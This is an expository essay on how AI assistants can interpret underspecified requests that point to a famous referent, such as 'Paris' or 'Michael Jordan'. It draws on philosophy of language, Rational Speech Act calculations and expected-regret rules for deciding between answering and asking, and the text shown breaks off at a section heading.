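# How AI models should resolve underspecified requests that point toward a single famous referent

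## Requests that fit many things and suggest one

People often ask AI models for things without fully specifying them. One user wants a three-day itinerary for Paris, which could mean the French capital, a town in Texas or one of many other places. Another asks where Michael Jordan studied, a name shared by a basketball player, a well-known machine learning researcher and many private citizens. A third asks an image model to draw "a video game plumber", which could be any plumber from any game. Still, most readers immediately think of the French capital, the basketball player and Nintendo's Mario.

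These requests are underspecified because their words fit more than one target, so the hearer needs other information to tell which one the speaker means. The referent is the person, place or thing the speaker means, and a candidate is anything the words could fit. The famous candidate is the one that most people in the relevant community know and think of first. Salience is how strongly a candidate stands out to speaker and hearer, whether because they can see it, have just been talking about it or know it as famous. The prior is the probability of each candidate before considering the speaker's choice of words. For example, far more people want itineraries for Paris in France than for Paris in Texas, so the French city has the higher prior. Rational speech act (RSA) models, which treat reference mathematically, start from the prior and then adjust it for the speaker's choice of words.

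In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) formally define a query q as ambiguous when A(q), its set of valid solutions, has more than one member. They also define a preference set P, the smallest set of further specifications that leaves a single solution. On average, the general-knowledge questions they worked with had 3.2 interpretations and needed only 1.26 specifications, so one well-chosen fact is usually enough. The definition counts solutions but doesn't account for how likely each one is, so "Paris" is ambiguous whether half of all users mean the French city or nearly all of them do.

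Underspecified questions are common even in the datasets researchers use to test models. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) ran a classifier over samples from four such datasets. The share it labeled underspecified ranged from about 16% in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, to 53% in FRAMES, whose questions take several steps to answer. These figures are rough, since the classifier matched expert labels on only 77% of a hand-checked sample. Some underspecified questions lack necessary information ("what's the capital?"), and others contain an ambiguous reference ("the Giants", which could be a football or baseball team). Others leave open the perspective (did the First World War break out politically or militarily?) or the standard (the "best" smartwatch). Famous candidates appear mainly in questions with an ambiguous reference.

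### Names, definite descriptions and indefinite descriptions

When someone uses a shared name, they nearly always mean one particular person or thing, but the hearer can't tell from the name alone which one they mean, or even that the name is shared. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguity that a reader can detect from a question's wording from ambiguity that depends on knowledge. "Who won?" plainly lacks something, while "Where did Michael Jordan study?" looks complete to anyone who has heard of only one Michael Jordan.

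Names also differ in how much more famous the best-known bearer is than the others. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a test of how well models clarify ambiguous requests. They excluded "What is Neymar known for?" because the Brazilian footballer is so dominant a referent that asking which Neymar was meant would be unnatural. They kept "What did Bernoulli discover?" because several notable scientists had that surname. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) contains similar instructions for marking ambiguous phrases, which count a shared name if two or more well-known entities bear it. However, if an office or record has had more than one holder in roughly the past 20 years, the instructions favour marking the phrase even if one answer is more famous. These labelling rules were not derived from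 what users want, and they keep the names most dominated by one bearer out of the data.

A definite description such as "the president" gives more information than a name because it specifies a role, but it still fits hundreds of people at any moment, and more over time. To identify the person, the hearer needs to know the country, company or university, and usually the date.

"A video game plumber" is an indefinite description, and grammatically it refers to nobody. The person who typed it may have Mario in mind and not recall the name, or may want any plumber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this distinction, drawn from Peter Ludlow and Stephen Neale, with a teacher talking about an exam. A teacher who announces "I witnessed a student cheating" knows which student and is withholding the name. A teacher who knows only that someone stole the answer sheet can also say that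 "a student cheated", with no particular student in mind and perhaps several to blame. A model asked for the plumber likewise has to work out whether the user means a particular character before working out which one. If the user doesn't, the scheme of Dutta and colleagues allows any reasonable assumption about details the user leaves out and does not care about. Descriptions like this one can also lead an image model to draw a famous character nobody named, an effect known as indirect anchoring.

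### The most salient F

Definite descriptions troubled philosophers because they rarely fit just one thing. On Bertrand Russell's analysis, "the F is G" means that there is exactly one F and it is G. P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that someone who says "the table is covered with books" does not mean that the world contains only one table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews proposed repairs to Russell's analysis. One adds unspoken material, so that the speaker means "the table over there", but nothing in the sentence fixes which material to add. Another narrows the set of things the sentence is about. "Everyone came to the party" is not about everyone on earth, and "the table" can likewise be about the only table in the relevant surroundings. That repair has trouble with "I put the book on the book", because the surroundings have to contain two books.

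In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) dropped the requirement that "the F" can refer only when there is exactly one F. He pointed out that "The pig is grunting, but the pig with floppy ears is not grunting" can be true, which requires two pigs in the domain. He proposed that "the F" denotes the most salient F, according to a ranking that the context supplies.

The salience ranking changes as people talk. Lewis imagines a room in Princeton where a cat named Bruce is dashing about, so "the cat" denotes Bruce. After several sentences about Albert, a cat who lives in New Zealand, "the cat" denotes Albert. Then Lewis says "The cat is going to pounce on you!" Albert cannot pounce from New Zealand, so the remark would be false unless "the cat" denoted Bruce, and Bruce becomes the most salient cat again. Lewis calls this accommodation. A remark can make something salient if the remark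 would otherwise be unacceptable. Indefinite descriptions can also change the ranking. "A cat is on the lawn" refers to no particular cat, but afterward "the cat" can denote the one that prompted the remark.

Lewis's rule was one option among several. Coppock (2022), in an overview of definite descriptions, describes theories that keep the uniqueness requirement and tie it to a salient referent, situation, domain or function. Under Lewis's rule, a model that receives "the president" when many people fit should choose the most salient one. But Lewis expressly sets aside cases where two candidates tie for salience or none is salient, which is when a human hearer would be most likely to ask.

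### Common ground

Successful reference draws on common ground, meaning what speaker and listener both know or assume, and take each other to know or assume. A cat that only the speaker can see doesn't help the listener work out which cat is meant. In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, Clark and Marshall (1981) worked out how much common ground a reference seems to require. In their example, Ann asks Bob whether he has ever seen the film showing at the Roxy tonight, meaning *Monkey Business*. The reference succeeds if Bob identifies the right film without having to ask.

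Ann needs to know more than what is showing. Suppose she and Bob both read in the early newspaper that it was *A Day at the Races*, and only Ann saw the correction in the late edition. Bob will think of the wrong film. Now suppose Bob also saw the correction, and Ann knows he did, but he doesn't know that she saw it. He will still think she means *A Day at the Races*. Clark and Marshall keep adding layers of what each person knows about the other's knowledge, and show that every layer can fail in the same way, without end. Yet people produce phrases like Ann's in seconds.

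Their solution is that people look for grounds that establish all the layers at once. Two people who see each other looking at a candle on the table between them have nothing further to check. Such grounds can come from shared experience, which includes what both people can see and what one of them has already mentioned, or from shared community. For example, two people who know each other to be educated Americans can assume that both know who the first president was. This assumes that both belong to the community and know that they do, and that everyone in it knows the fact.

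A famous candidate is a good guess only to the extent that the hearer has the right community in mind, because fame depends on the community. Clark and Marshall observe that proper names are the standard way of referring to things that a whole community knows. "The president" can work similarly. At Stanford it may mean the head of the university, but a speaker who hasn't established that both parties belong to Stanford risks being misunderstood.

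The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the two sources personal and communal common ground and argues that artificial agents are short of both. A chatbot has no hometown and few biographical memories to share, and on this account the only community an English-speaking chatbot has in common with people is "English speakers". This understates what current models know, since they can follow a nuclear physicist's talk of quarks well enough. The more serious problem is that they have little evidence about the user. A passer-by who gives directions hears an accent and knows which street they are both standing in. A model may have only what the user has written and any location or profile that the application supplies.

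### Famous, salient, probable and meant

A system that assumes the wrong community can misread a place name such as "Paris", which fits more than 140 places. *Geotagging with Local Lexicons to Build Indexes for Textually-Specified Spatial Data* (Lieberman, Samet and Sankaranarayanan, 2010) studies software that reads news articles and maps the places they mention. One existing system, MetaCarta, assumed that "Paris" meant the French city about 95% of the time and placed it there unless there was strong evidence to the contrary. This rule put a theatre marquee in France when the *Paris News*, a local paper in Texas, reported on the marquee's restoration in "downtown Paris".

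The newspaper's readers would have recognised the town immediately. Lieberman and colleagues argue that people have a local lexicon of nearby places, which usually overrides the global lexicon of prominent ones. For people around Columbus, Ohio, the local lexicon includes nearby places called Dublin, London and Amsterdam. A figure of 95% that is accurate across all documents may therefore be badly wrong for one readership.

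The most famous referent of a name, the most salient one, the most probable one and the one the user means are usually the same, but all four can differ. Suppose a user whose profile gives Dallas as home has been telling an assistant about a sister's move to Paris, Kentucky, and then writes, "What is there to do in Paris? I want to drive over in the morning and be home for dinner." The French capital is the most famous candidate. Paris, Kentucky, is the most salient, at least until the remark about dinner, because they have just been discussing it. Paris, Texas, is the most probable, because it is the one within a morning's drive of Dallas. But the user is spending the month in Nashville and means Paris, Tennessee. The user hasn't mentioned Nashville, and nothing else in the conversation points to Tennessee. The assistant can only act on what is probable, even though the user will judge the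 answer by what they meant.

A speaker can even mean something that the words don't fit. In an example from Saul Kripke, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone sees Johnson raking leaves in the distance, mistakes him for Jones and says that Jones is working up a sweat. The name refers to Jones, but the speaker is talking about Johnson, so a hearer who considered only people named Jones would not identify the right man.

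### Four ways to respond

A model can respond to such a request in four ways, or combine them. Suppose a user asks where Michael Jordan studied. The model can choose one candidate without saying so and answer "the University of North Carolina." It can state its assumption, saying that the basketball player Michael Jordan studied there, so that a user who meant the computer scientist will notice. It can ask which Michael Jordan the user means before answering. Or it can cover several candidates, saying that the basketball player studied at North Carolina and the computer scientist earned his doctorate at the University of California, San Diego. A model can also cover several candidates across replies, as when an image model that receives "a video game plumber" four times draws Mario once and invents three other plumbers.

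A model can also combine an answer with a question, for instance by answering about the basketball player and asking at the end whether the user meant someone else. Asking leads to further choices, so Ta and colleagues score the whole dialogue, including what the model asks and whether it stops asking once the meaning is clear.

Researchers have not studied the four responses equally. According to Dutta and colleagues, earlier evaluations of ambiguity largely measured how well a model covered several interpretations, while their own test compares assuming with asking. In their test, a simulated user corrects the model whenever an answer conflicts with what the user wanted. They count each correction as an incorrect assumption if the model had not asked about that point. Silent and announced wrong guesses count equally.

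## The case for answering about the most probable referent

An AI model that answers a question about "Paris" by assuming the user means the French capital is guessing, but it has evidence beyond the capital's fame. People choose their words expecting someone to interpret them. If most users who wanted Paris, Texas, would have typed "Texas", then leaving the word out is evidence that a user means the French capital. This argument comes from the theory of coordination and the psychology of conversation, and Rational Speech Act (RSA) models make it precise enough to test.

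### Reference as a coordination problem

The economist Thomas Schelling once asked people to choose a time and place to meet a friend in New York City on a given day, with no way to agree on either beforehand. Most picked noon at Grand Central Station, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). Schelling told the Richmond Fed (2005) that he designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without communicating. He called an answer like Grand Central a focal point. It works because each friend expects the other to think of it, even if the station is not pleasant or convenient for either of them.

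Lewis built a theory on Schelling's idea in *Convention*, ten years before his paper on scorekeeping. He defines a coordination problem as a situation in which people's choices affect one another and their interests mostly coincide. There must also be at least two combinations of choices where, if any one person acted differently, that person would lose and nobody else would gain. In one of his examples, a telephone call cuts out, and the two people reconnect only if one calls back while the other waits, though it hardly matters which one calls.

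Reference has the same structure. The speaker chooses words, the hearer chooses a referent, and both succeed if the hearer picks what the speaker meant. More than one convention would work. English speakers could use "Paris" for the town in Texas and "Paris, France" for the capital, and nobody would be worse off as long as everyone did it.

Reasoning about payoffs alone doesn't lead two people to settle on the same scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two diners who want to meet at one of two equally good restaurants. Under the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of rational choice in such games, each diner should pick a restaurant at random, so they would miss each other half the time. People do better because one option usually stands out. For Lewis, an option is salient if it is unique in some way that people will notice, will expect each other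 to notice, and so on. It could even be uniquely bad.

Precedent is one source of salience. If two people met at a certain corner yesterday, they will both tend to go back there today. A solution like this becomes a convention when a whole population repeats it. On Lewis's definition, everyone conforms to the regularity, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform as long as nearly everyone else does. People must also have roughly the same preferences about the outcomes, and there must be an incompatible regularity they would have been content to follow if others had. All of this has to be common knowledge. Most English speakers' use of "Paris" on its own for the French capital fits the definition well. The rival regularity also exists on a small scale, in places where people use a famous name for a nearby town.

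Lewis adds that people don't need to know the same precedents. Someone who has driven all over the United States and seen only people driving on the right can infer that an oncoming driver has had much the same experience, even if the two have never seen any of the same cars. Similarly, a language model trained on a vast number of sentences about Paris has no history with a particular user, but both have often encountered the word used for the French city. Lewis's inference depends on having no reason to suspect an abnormal sample, and a model has such a reason when the user belongs to a community whose talk makes up little of its training text.

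Philosophers have criticized the role Lewis gives to salience. Margaret Gilbert objects that noticing which option stands out gives nobody a reason to choose it, since others may not. Brian Skyrms asks how people come to have common knowledge that everyone will choose the salient option. These objections are strongest for strangers who face a problem for the first time, as in New York. But people have long used "Paris" successfully to mean the capital, which gives a hearer a reason to expect the next speaker to do the same.

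Robert Sugden, who defends a role for salience, points out that even a long record of past cases fits many patterns, and people can coordinate only if they extend the same one. Someone who has heard "Paris" used for the French city a thousand times could conclude that it means the French city, or that it means whichever Paris the people in the conversation care about most. The two patterns agree in nearly every past case, but they give different answers when somebody near Paris, Texas, asks where to eat in Paris.

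Unlike Schelling's subjects, who could not communicate, an AI model can ask the user what they mean. Lewis regards explicit agreement as an especially good way to coordinate. But he says people do without it by choice when they are already satisfied with their expectations of each other, and by necessity when communicating would be more trouble than the better chance of success is worth. On his account, then, answering without asking is reasonable if those expectations are strong enough.

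### The design assumption

The psychology of conversation gives a reason to think that they often are. In an example from Clark and Murphy's *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* (1982), Anne mentions "the man you met yesterday" to Pierre. Pierre may have met many men yesterday, but Jacques is the only one whom he and Anne both know he met, so he infers that she means Jacques. He is assuming that Anne has good reason to believe he can readily identify a single man from their common ground. Clark and Murphy call this the design assumption, because speakers design what they say for a particular audience.

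Their next example shows why this assumption matters. According to an earlier theory by the psychologist David Olson, a description succeeds if it distinguishes the object from the relevant alternatives. Suppose Anne points at two men and says, "Look at that man." By Olson's standard she has failed, since the phrase fits either of them. But if one of the men is dressed like Napoleon, Pierre will look at him without hesitation. Anne evidently expected Pierre to know which man she meant, so he can infer that she meant the distinctive one. The French capital stands out in the same way among all the places called Paris.

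Clark and Murphy also report that most people who read "The photographer asked the man to do a Napoleon for the camera" understood that the man should tuck a hand inside his coat. They could not interpret doing "a Nancy King" to a salad, because Nancy King was an invented name, but they understood the phrase when the experimenters first told them a suitable story about her. Fame, like the story, gave hearers something the speaker could count on them to know. An experiment with a photograph of President Reagan beside a little-known official supports the same reasoning.

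A general-purpose assistant usually has little information about the user's life. Under the design assumption, this is a reason to answer about the famous referent. A user who realises how little the assistant has to go on, and who wants Paris, Texas, has good reason to add the word "Texas", because nothing else would indicate which Paris they mean. Two neighbours in Texas could leave it out. The less context two parties share, the more a cooperative speaker has to rely on general knowledge, which favours the famous candidate. The argument is weaker for products that have more information about the user, or that users believe do. Someone who has given an application access to their location may reasonably expect it to consider nearby places first.

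Besides taking effort to type, extra words can suggest a contrast the speaker doesn't intend. Clark and Murphy observe that "Sit in the desk chair" sounds odd in a room with only one chair, since it implies there is another. A woman with only one car who says that "my Ferrari" is out front seems to be showing off. Similarly, "a three-day itinerary for Paris, France" suggests that the user might have meant another Paris. Users who mean the capital therefore have a mild reason to leave out "France", while those who mean the Texas town have a strong reason to include "Texas".

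Evidence about how people describe objects fits this pattern. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which speakers had to pick out the only banana present, so "the banana" would have been enough. Speakers never mentioned the colour of a yellow banana, sometimes mentioned the colour of a brown one, and almost always mentioned the colour of a blue one. People mention what a hearer wouldn't expect, even when they don't need to. Degen and colleagues also find that speakers often include unnecessary details, such as the colour in "the small blue pin" when only one pin is small. If people add words they don't need, it is more telling when someone leaves out a word they would have needed. The comparison with place names is only an analogy, since these were descriptions of visible objects and Degen and colleagues expressly exclude proper names.

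A speaker can also misjudge what the listener knows. A user who has talked about Texas all morning in another conversation, and assumes that the assistant remembers, will mislead it even by wording the request to fit what they think it knows.

### The calculation for "Paris"

Rational Speech Act (RSA) models express this reasoning mathematically. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced the approach with simple games in which people guessed which object a word referred to. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) describes the version now in common use and traces it to Lewis's signaling games, in which one party observes something, sends a signal, and does well if the other party responds correctly.

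The model has three parts. It starts with a literal listener, who knows what the words can mean and how probable each meaning was beforehand:

L₀(m | u) ∝ true(u, m) × P(m)

Here m is a possible meaning, u is an utterance and P(m) is the prior. true(u, m) equals 1 if the utterance literally fits the meaning and 0 otherwise. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the final step is to divide by the total, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

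Next comes a speaker, who knows the meaning and chooses an utterance by imagining how the literal listener would take it:

S(u | m) ∝ exp(α × (ln L₀(m | u) − cost(u)))

The logarithm measures informativeness. It is 0 when the listener would be certain of the right meaning and falls as the listener becomes less likely to find it. The cost stands for length, effort or anything else that makes an utterance less attractive. α (alpha) sets how strictly the speaker maximizes informativeness minus cost. When α is 0 the speaker picks utterances at random, and when it is large the speaker almost always picks the best one.

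The last part is a pragmatic listener, who hears the utterance and works backward with Bayes' rule, asking how likely a speaker with each meaning would have been to say it:

L₁(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) × P(m)

Suppose that "Paris" can mean only the French capital or the town in Texas, and that 80% of the people who ask about Paris want the capital and 20% want the town. A speaker can say "Paris", at a cost of 0, or "Paris, France" or "Paris, Texas", at a cost of 0.5 each. Let α be 1.

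A literal listener who hears "Paris" assigns probability 0.8 to France and 0.2 to Texas, but is certain after hearing "Paris, France" or "Paris, Texas". With α at 1, the speaker weights each phrase by the literal listener's probability for the intended city multiplied by e^(−cost). The longer phrase that names the intended city has a weight of e^(−0.5), or about 0.607. A speaker who means France therefore says "Paris" with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.607), or 0.569, and a speaker who means Texas says it with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.607), or 0.248.

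The pragmatic listener multiplies each of these by the prior, which gives 0.569 × 0.8 = 0.455 for France and 0.248 × 0.2 = 0.050 for Texas. Dividing 0.455 by the total of 0.505 gives a probability of about 0.90 that the speaker means France.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 users asking about Paris, 8,000 want the French capital, and about 4,550 of them write only "Paris". The other 2,000 want the town in Texas, but about 1,504 of them write "Paris, Texas", leaving 496 who write only "Paris". Because most users who want the Texas town say so, guessing the French capital for a bare "Paris" is wrong only about 10% of the time, half the rate the prior alone would suggest.

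With α at 2, speakers choose their words more carefully. A speaker who means France now says "Paris" with probability 0.635, and one who means Texas says it with probability 0.098. The pragmatic listener's probability that "Paris" means France rises to about 0.96. In the limit of a perfectly rational speaker it reaches 1, because that speaker always picks the phrase with the higher score. The longer phrase scores −0.5, while "Paris" scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 for someone who means France and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for someone who means Texas, so the first always says "Paris" and the second never does.

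The inference is strongest when one candidate is far more probable than the others. With α back at 1 and an even prior, neither speaker has more reason than the other to add a word, so the probability stays at 0.50. A prior of 0.60 rises only to 0.65, but a prior of 0.95 rises to about 0.993. The argument therefore applies to famous candidates and gives little support to guessing among evenly matched ones.

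The numbers are illustrative. In the main calculation, 43% of the people who want the French capital write "Paris, France", which seems far more than would in practice. However, the result depends only on the ratio between the rates at which the two groups write only "Paris". If 95% of those who want the capital and 10% of those who want the Texas town wrote only "Paris", the probability that the writer meant France would be about 0.97. Anyone who could measure those two rates among real users would not need the assumptions about cost and α.

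If the effort penalty for each longer phrase were 2 instead of 0.5, people who meant Texas would leave out the extra word more often, and the figure for France would fall from 0.90 to about 0.85. An assistant can therefore infer less from an omission when extra words take more effort, as they might for somebody dictating in a hurry.

### When speaker and hearer expect different things

Everything so far has assumed that the speaker imagines a listener with the same prior as the real one, but not all RSA models do this. Degen notes that researchers differ over whether to give the literal listener a prior that favours some meanings, and Degen and colleagues' model leaves it out. Frank and Goodman's original version has the same effect, because their speaker chooses each word in inverse proportion to the number of objects it fits. "Paris" fits two places and each longer phrase fits one, so a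 speaker says "Paris" a third of the time whichever place they mean. Hearing "Paris" therefore tells the pragmatic listener nothing about which place is meant, and the prior of 0.80 stays unchanged.

Leaving the prior out of the speaker's reasoning may be sensible for objects on a screen, but it is much less plausible for Paris. Few people who ask about the Texas town expect a stranger to think of it as readily as the French capital, and the design assumption requires them to consider what the stranger will think of. If they do, 0.90 is a better estimate than 0.80.

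But speakers may expect the listener to favour a different referent. Suppose the user lives near Paris, Texas, and treats the assistant as though it were a neighbour, who would think of the town with probability 0.8 and the French capital with probability 0.2. The assistant knows this but keeps its own prior, because it has good evidence that even among such users 80% of requests are about France. The speakers' probabilities of saying "Paris" alone are now swapped. Someone who means France says it with probability 0.248, since a neighbour would probably think of the Texas town, and someone who means Texas says it with probability 0.569. The pragmatic listener gets 0.248 × 0.8 = 0.198 for France and 0.569 × 0.2 = 0.114 for Texas, which makes France about 0.64 probable.

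| Prior that the speaker expects the listener to have (France / Texas) | α | Chance of saying "Paris" if France is meant | Chance of saying "Paris" if Texas is meant | Probability of France after hearing "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 1 | 0.569 | 0.248 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 2 | 0.635 | 0.098 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 0.452 | 0.452 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 1 | 0.248 | 0.569 | 0.64 |
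| 0.2 / 0.8 | 2 | 0.098 | 0.635 | 0.38 |

The French capital is equally famous in every row, and the assistant's prior is always 0.8. Only the speaker's expectations and care over words differ, but the result ranges from near certainty that the speaker means France to a better than even chance that they mean Texas. When speakers are careful, the famous candidate is a safer guess if expectations match and a worse one if they don't. In the last row, most users want France, but an assistant that understood their expectations should still answer about Texas, because nearly all of those who want France have already said so.

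An assistant that doesn't know of the mismatch is more worrying. It will calculate 0.90 from the first row when the correct figure is 0.64, so it will be wrong more than three times as often as it believes, and it can't detect the mismatch from the word "Paris". The original argument from coordination also depends on shared expectations, since Grand Central works as a meeting place only for people who expect each other to think of it. Frank and Goodman also define the prior as contextual salience, which they take to capture knowledge that speaker and listener share. They saw no way to calculate it in advance and measured it by asking people which object a speaker probably meant by an unknown word.

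A speaker may also not know that a name is shared. Someone who has heard only of the lesser-known person or place will always use the name without qualification. If everyone who wanted the Texas town were unaware of the capital, while those who wanted the capital behaved as in the first row, hearing "Paris" would lower the probability that the speaker means the capital to about 0.69. Everyone in Texas has probably heard of the French capital, but a student might well know one Bernoulli from a course and never have heard of the others.

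How closely real speakers resemble the speaker in the equations is an open question. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, a 2016 review, Goodman and Frank describe RSA as capturing the "perhaps optimistic" assumptions that listeners make about speakers, and acknowledge a large body of evidence that speakers are egocentric, prone to error, and choose their words under time pressure. A person typing a short query to a chatbot while doing something else may leave out "Texas" for no reason. Such carelessness moves the estimate back toward the prior, which is still high for a dominant candidate. Egocentric speakers weaken the inference more, because they leave the word out precisely when they have been thinking about their own Paris.

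### From a probability to a decision

An RSA model assigns probabilities to the candidates but does not determine what a listener should do with them. Picking the most probable candidate is an extra step that gives the largest number of correct guesses, but people care about more than that number. Lewis shows why in *Convention*, using games in which one player has to decide whether to rely on the other. When success is worth 1 and failure 0 whichever option the player chooses, anything above 0.5 confidence is enough to rely on the other player. In another game, relying on the other player is worth 3 if the player is right and -26 if not, while the cautious option is worth 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the player should rely on the other only with more than 0.9 confidence.

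In that second game, only one of the Paris figures clears the threshold. The pragmatic listener's 0.90 barely passes (it is 0.902 before rounding), while the prior of 0.80 is too low and the mismatched speaker's 0.64 is far too low. A user asking about museums loses only a few seconds if the assistant picks the wrong city, so 0.64 may be enough there, but 0.90 may be too low for a non-refundable hotel booking. The equations don't account for these stakes. Expected regret is one way to include them, by weighting each possible mistake by its probability and size.

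The calculation favours an answer about Paris, France, but it gives the assistant no reason to leave that assumption unstated. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe how, in conversation, speaker and hearer reach the mutual belief that the hearer has understood, adding to their common ground each time they do. If the user accepts an itinerary headed "Three days in Paris, France", both the user and the assistant have better grounds for interpreting "Paris" in the next message than they had in the first.

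## The case for asking which one is meant

The calculation for "Paris" assumes that the assistant must interpret the user's words without asking a question. In conversation, though, speakers count on listeners being able to reply, so someone may say only "Paris" because it is quick and the listener can always ask which one they mean. The case for asking starts from this expectation, and decision theory gives a rule for when a question is worth the trouble.

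### Finishing a reference together

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) criticise what they call the literary model of reference, in which a speaker, like an author, chooses a phrase that picks out one thing and leaves a silent reader to work out which. They argue that in conversation the speaker only presents a phrase, and the reference is complete when both people accept it. Usually the listener accepts it by letting the conversation continue. Otherwise, they correct, expand or replace the phrase until both accept it. In one recorded exchange, a visitor says they are staying "til uh Monday". The listener, unsure which Monday, checks that it means a week from tomorrow and carries on after hearing "yah".

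Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs studied this process with eight pairs of students. Each pair sat on opposite sides of a screen with the same 12 abstract figures. One student described the figures in order so that the other could arrange a matching set. They did this six times. In the first round, the describers used an average of 41 words per figure over 3.7 turns. By the sixth, they needed 8 words and about one turn. One student first described a figure as looking like a person ice skating with two arms out in front, and by the last round called it "the ice skater". The listeners asked for more description on 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last. The pairs got only 2% of the placements wrong.

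Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs propose that speaker and listener minimise their joint work, from the first phrase to its acceptance, whereas older theories held that speakers look for the shortest phrase that identifies the thing. They call this the principle of least collaborative effort. A short phrase followed by a question can take the pair less work than a perfect first phrase. Speakers may be short of time, or the full description may be too complex to take in at once. They may also not know what the listener will accept, so they try a phrase and leave the listener to object.

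That last reason applies well to people typing to an AI model. A user often can't tell what the assistant knows about them, and it may be easier to type "Paris" and wait for a question than to guess how much to explain. This weakens the argument from omission in the RSA calculation. If users who want Paris, Texas, expect the assistant to ask when in doubt, they have less reason to type "Texas", and the probability that a bare "Paris" means the French capital falls from 0.90 toward the prior of 0.80.

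The experiment doesn't show that listeners should question every short phrase. By the sixth round, listeners understood "the ice skater" without asking, and for most users "Paris" has an equally settled use from the start. The listeners in the experiment asked when they couldn't find the figure. But when a name has a famous referent, a listener may immediately think of the wrong Paris and notice no problem, so neither person corrects the mistake until it becomes apparent. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs acknowledge that a listener who lets the conversation continue may have failed to recognise a misunderstanding. An assistant therefore needs some basis for asking other than its own confusion.

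In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) write that understanding can never be perfect and that people seek it only "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which they call the grounding criterion. Someone who asks where you live in order to drive there needs a more exact answer than someone making small talk at a party.

### Clarification as a choice

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz turns this idea into a calculation. He describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz assigns each option one value if the user wants the service and another if they don't, then picks the option with the highest expected value. This produces two probability thresholds. The program does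 nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the higher one. The threshold for acting rises when an unwanted action would be more disruptive, such as when the user is concentrating on something else.

In *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, Paek and Horvitz (2000) applied the same reasoning to spoken conversation. They note that people seem to weigh the trouble of asking for clarification now against the trouble of sorting out a misunderstanding later. Their system estimated whether it had the user's attention, had recognized the words correctly and had identified the user's goal, then chose the response with the highest expected utility.

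One prototype acted as a receptionist on Microsoft's campus. When a visitor asked it to contact Fred Smith, the speech recogniser garbled the end of the request, but the visitor's goal was still clear enough for the system to offer to call Smith. Another visitor mentioned a friend on the third floor and asked whether to call him or have the receptionist do it. The system's best guess, which was wrong, was that this visitor wanted directions. Because the system gave that guess a probability of about one half, it asked the visitor to repeat the request instead of acting on the guess.

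Paek and Horvitz illustrated the system with conversations like these, which show how the method works but not how often it makes the right choice. In a companion report, *Grounding Criterion*, Horvitz and Paek (2000) used decision theory to express the criterion, "sufficient for current purposes", as a quantity a program can calculate.

### Expected regret

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, base the decision on expected regret, which is how much one stands to lose, on average, by acting now instead of with full information. The first step is to take one possible meaning, m, and compare a response, r, with the best response for that meaning:

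Regret(m, r) = (highest utility available if m is meant) − U(m, r)

Here U(m, r) is the utility of giving response r when the speaker means m. The second step is to multiply each regret by the probability of that meaning and add the results:

ExpRegret(r) = Σ P(m) × Regret(m, r)

The calculation uses the response that looks best on current information. Decision theorists also call the result the expected value of perfect information, because it is the most anyone should pay to learn the truth before acting.

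Suppose a user asks for hotels in Paris, and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.9 to the French capital. Asking which Paris they mean carries a penalty of 0.15, counting the user's time and annoyance. The best immediate response is a list of hotels in the capital. Its regret is 0 if the user meant the capital and 1 if they didn't, since they would have to read the wrong list and ask again. The expected regret is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. This is less than the 0.15 penalty for asking, so the assistant should answer.

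Now suppose the word "Paris" and the probability of 0.9 stay the same, but the user wants the assistant to book a non-refundable room, and booking in the wrong city causes a loss of 10. The expected regret is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, almost seven times the loss from asking, so the assistant should ask.

The general rule follows from the same steps. Let p be the probability of the leading candidate, L the loss from a wrong answer and q the cost of a question that settles the matter. The expected regret of answering is (1 − p) × L, so answering is better when

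(1 − p) × L < q, or equivalently p > 1 − q/L

With q at 0.15, the threshold depends on the loss as follows.

| Loss from a wrong answer (L) | Probability needed to answer without asking | Choice when p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.85 | Answer |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | Either |
| 10 | 0.985 | Ask |
| 100 | 0.9985 | Ask |

If the probability that the user means the famous referent is 0.9, a question is worth asking when a mistake would be more than ten times as bad as the question. At 0.99, the mistake would have to be more than a hundred times as bad. Only the ratio matters, so the units are arbitrary.

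Under the rule, a question also isn't worth asking when every candidate gives the same answer, even if the assistant has no idea which one the user means. Someone might ask for the current time in Paris when the only plausible candidates are the towns in Texas and Tennessee. Both are in the Central time zone, so the expected regret is 0. A rule that told the assistant to ask whenever it was unsure of the referent would produce an unnecessary question here.

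An assistant that doubts its own estimate has more reason to ask. In the earlier calculation, a bare "Paris" meant the French capital with probability 0.90 if the speaker's expectations matched the assistant's and 0.64 if they didn't. An assistant that considers the two cases equally likely should use the average, 0.77. Its expected regret for the list of hotels is 0.23, so it should ask. It would have answered without asking if it had assumed that expectations matched.

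### How people decide

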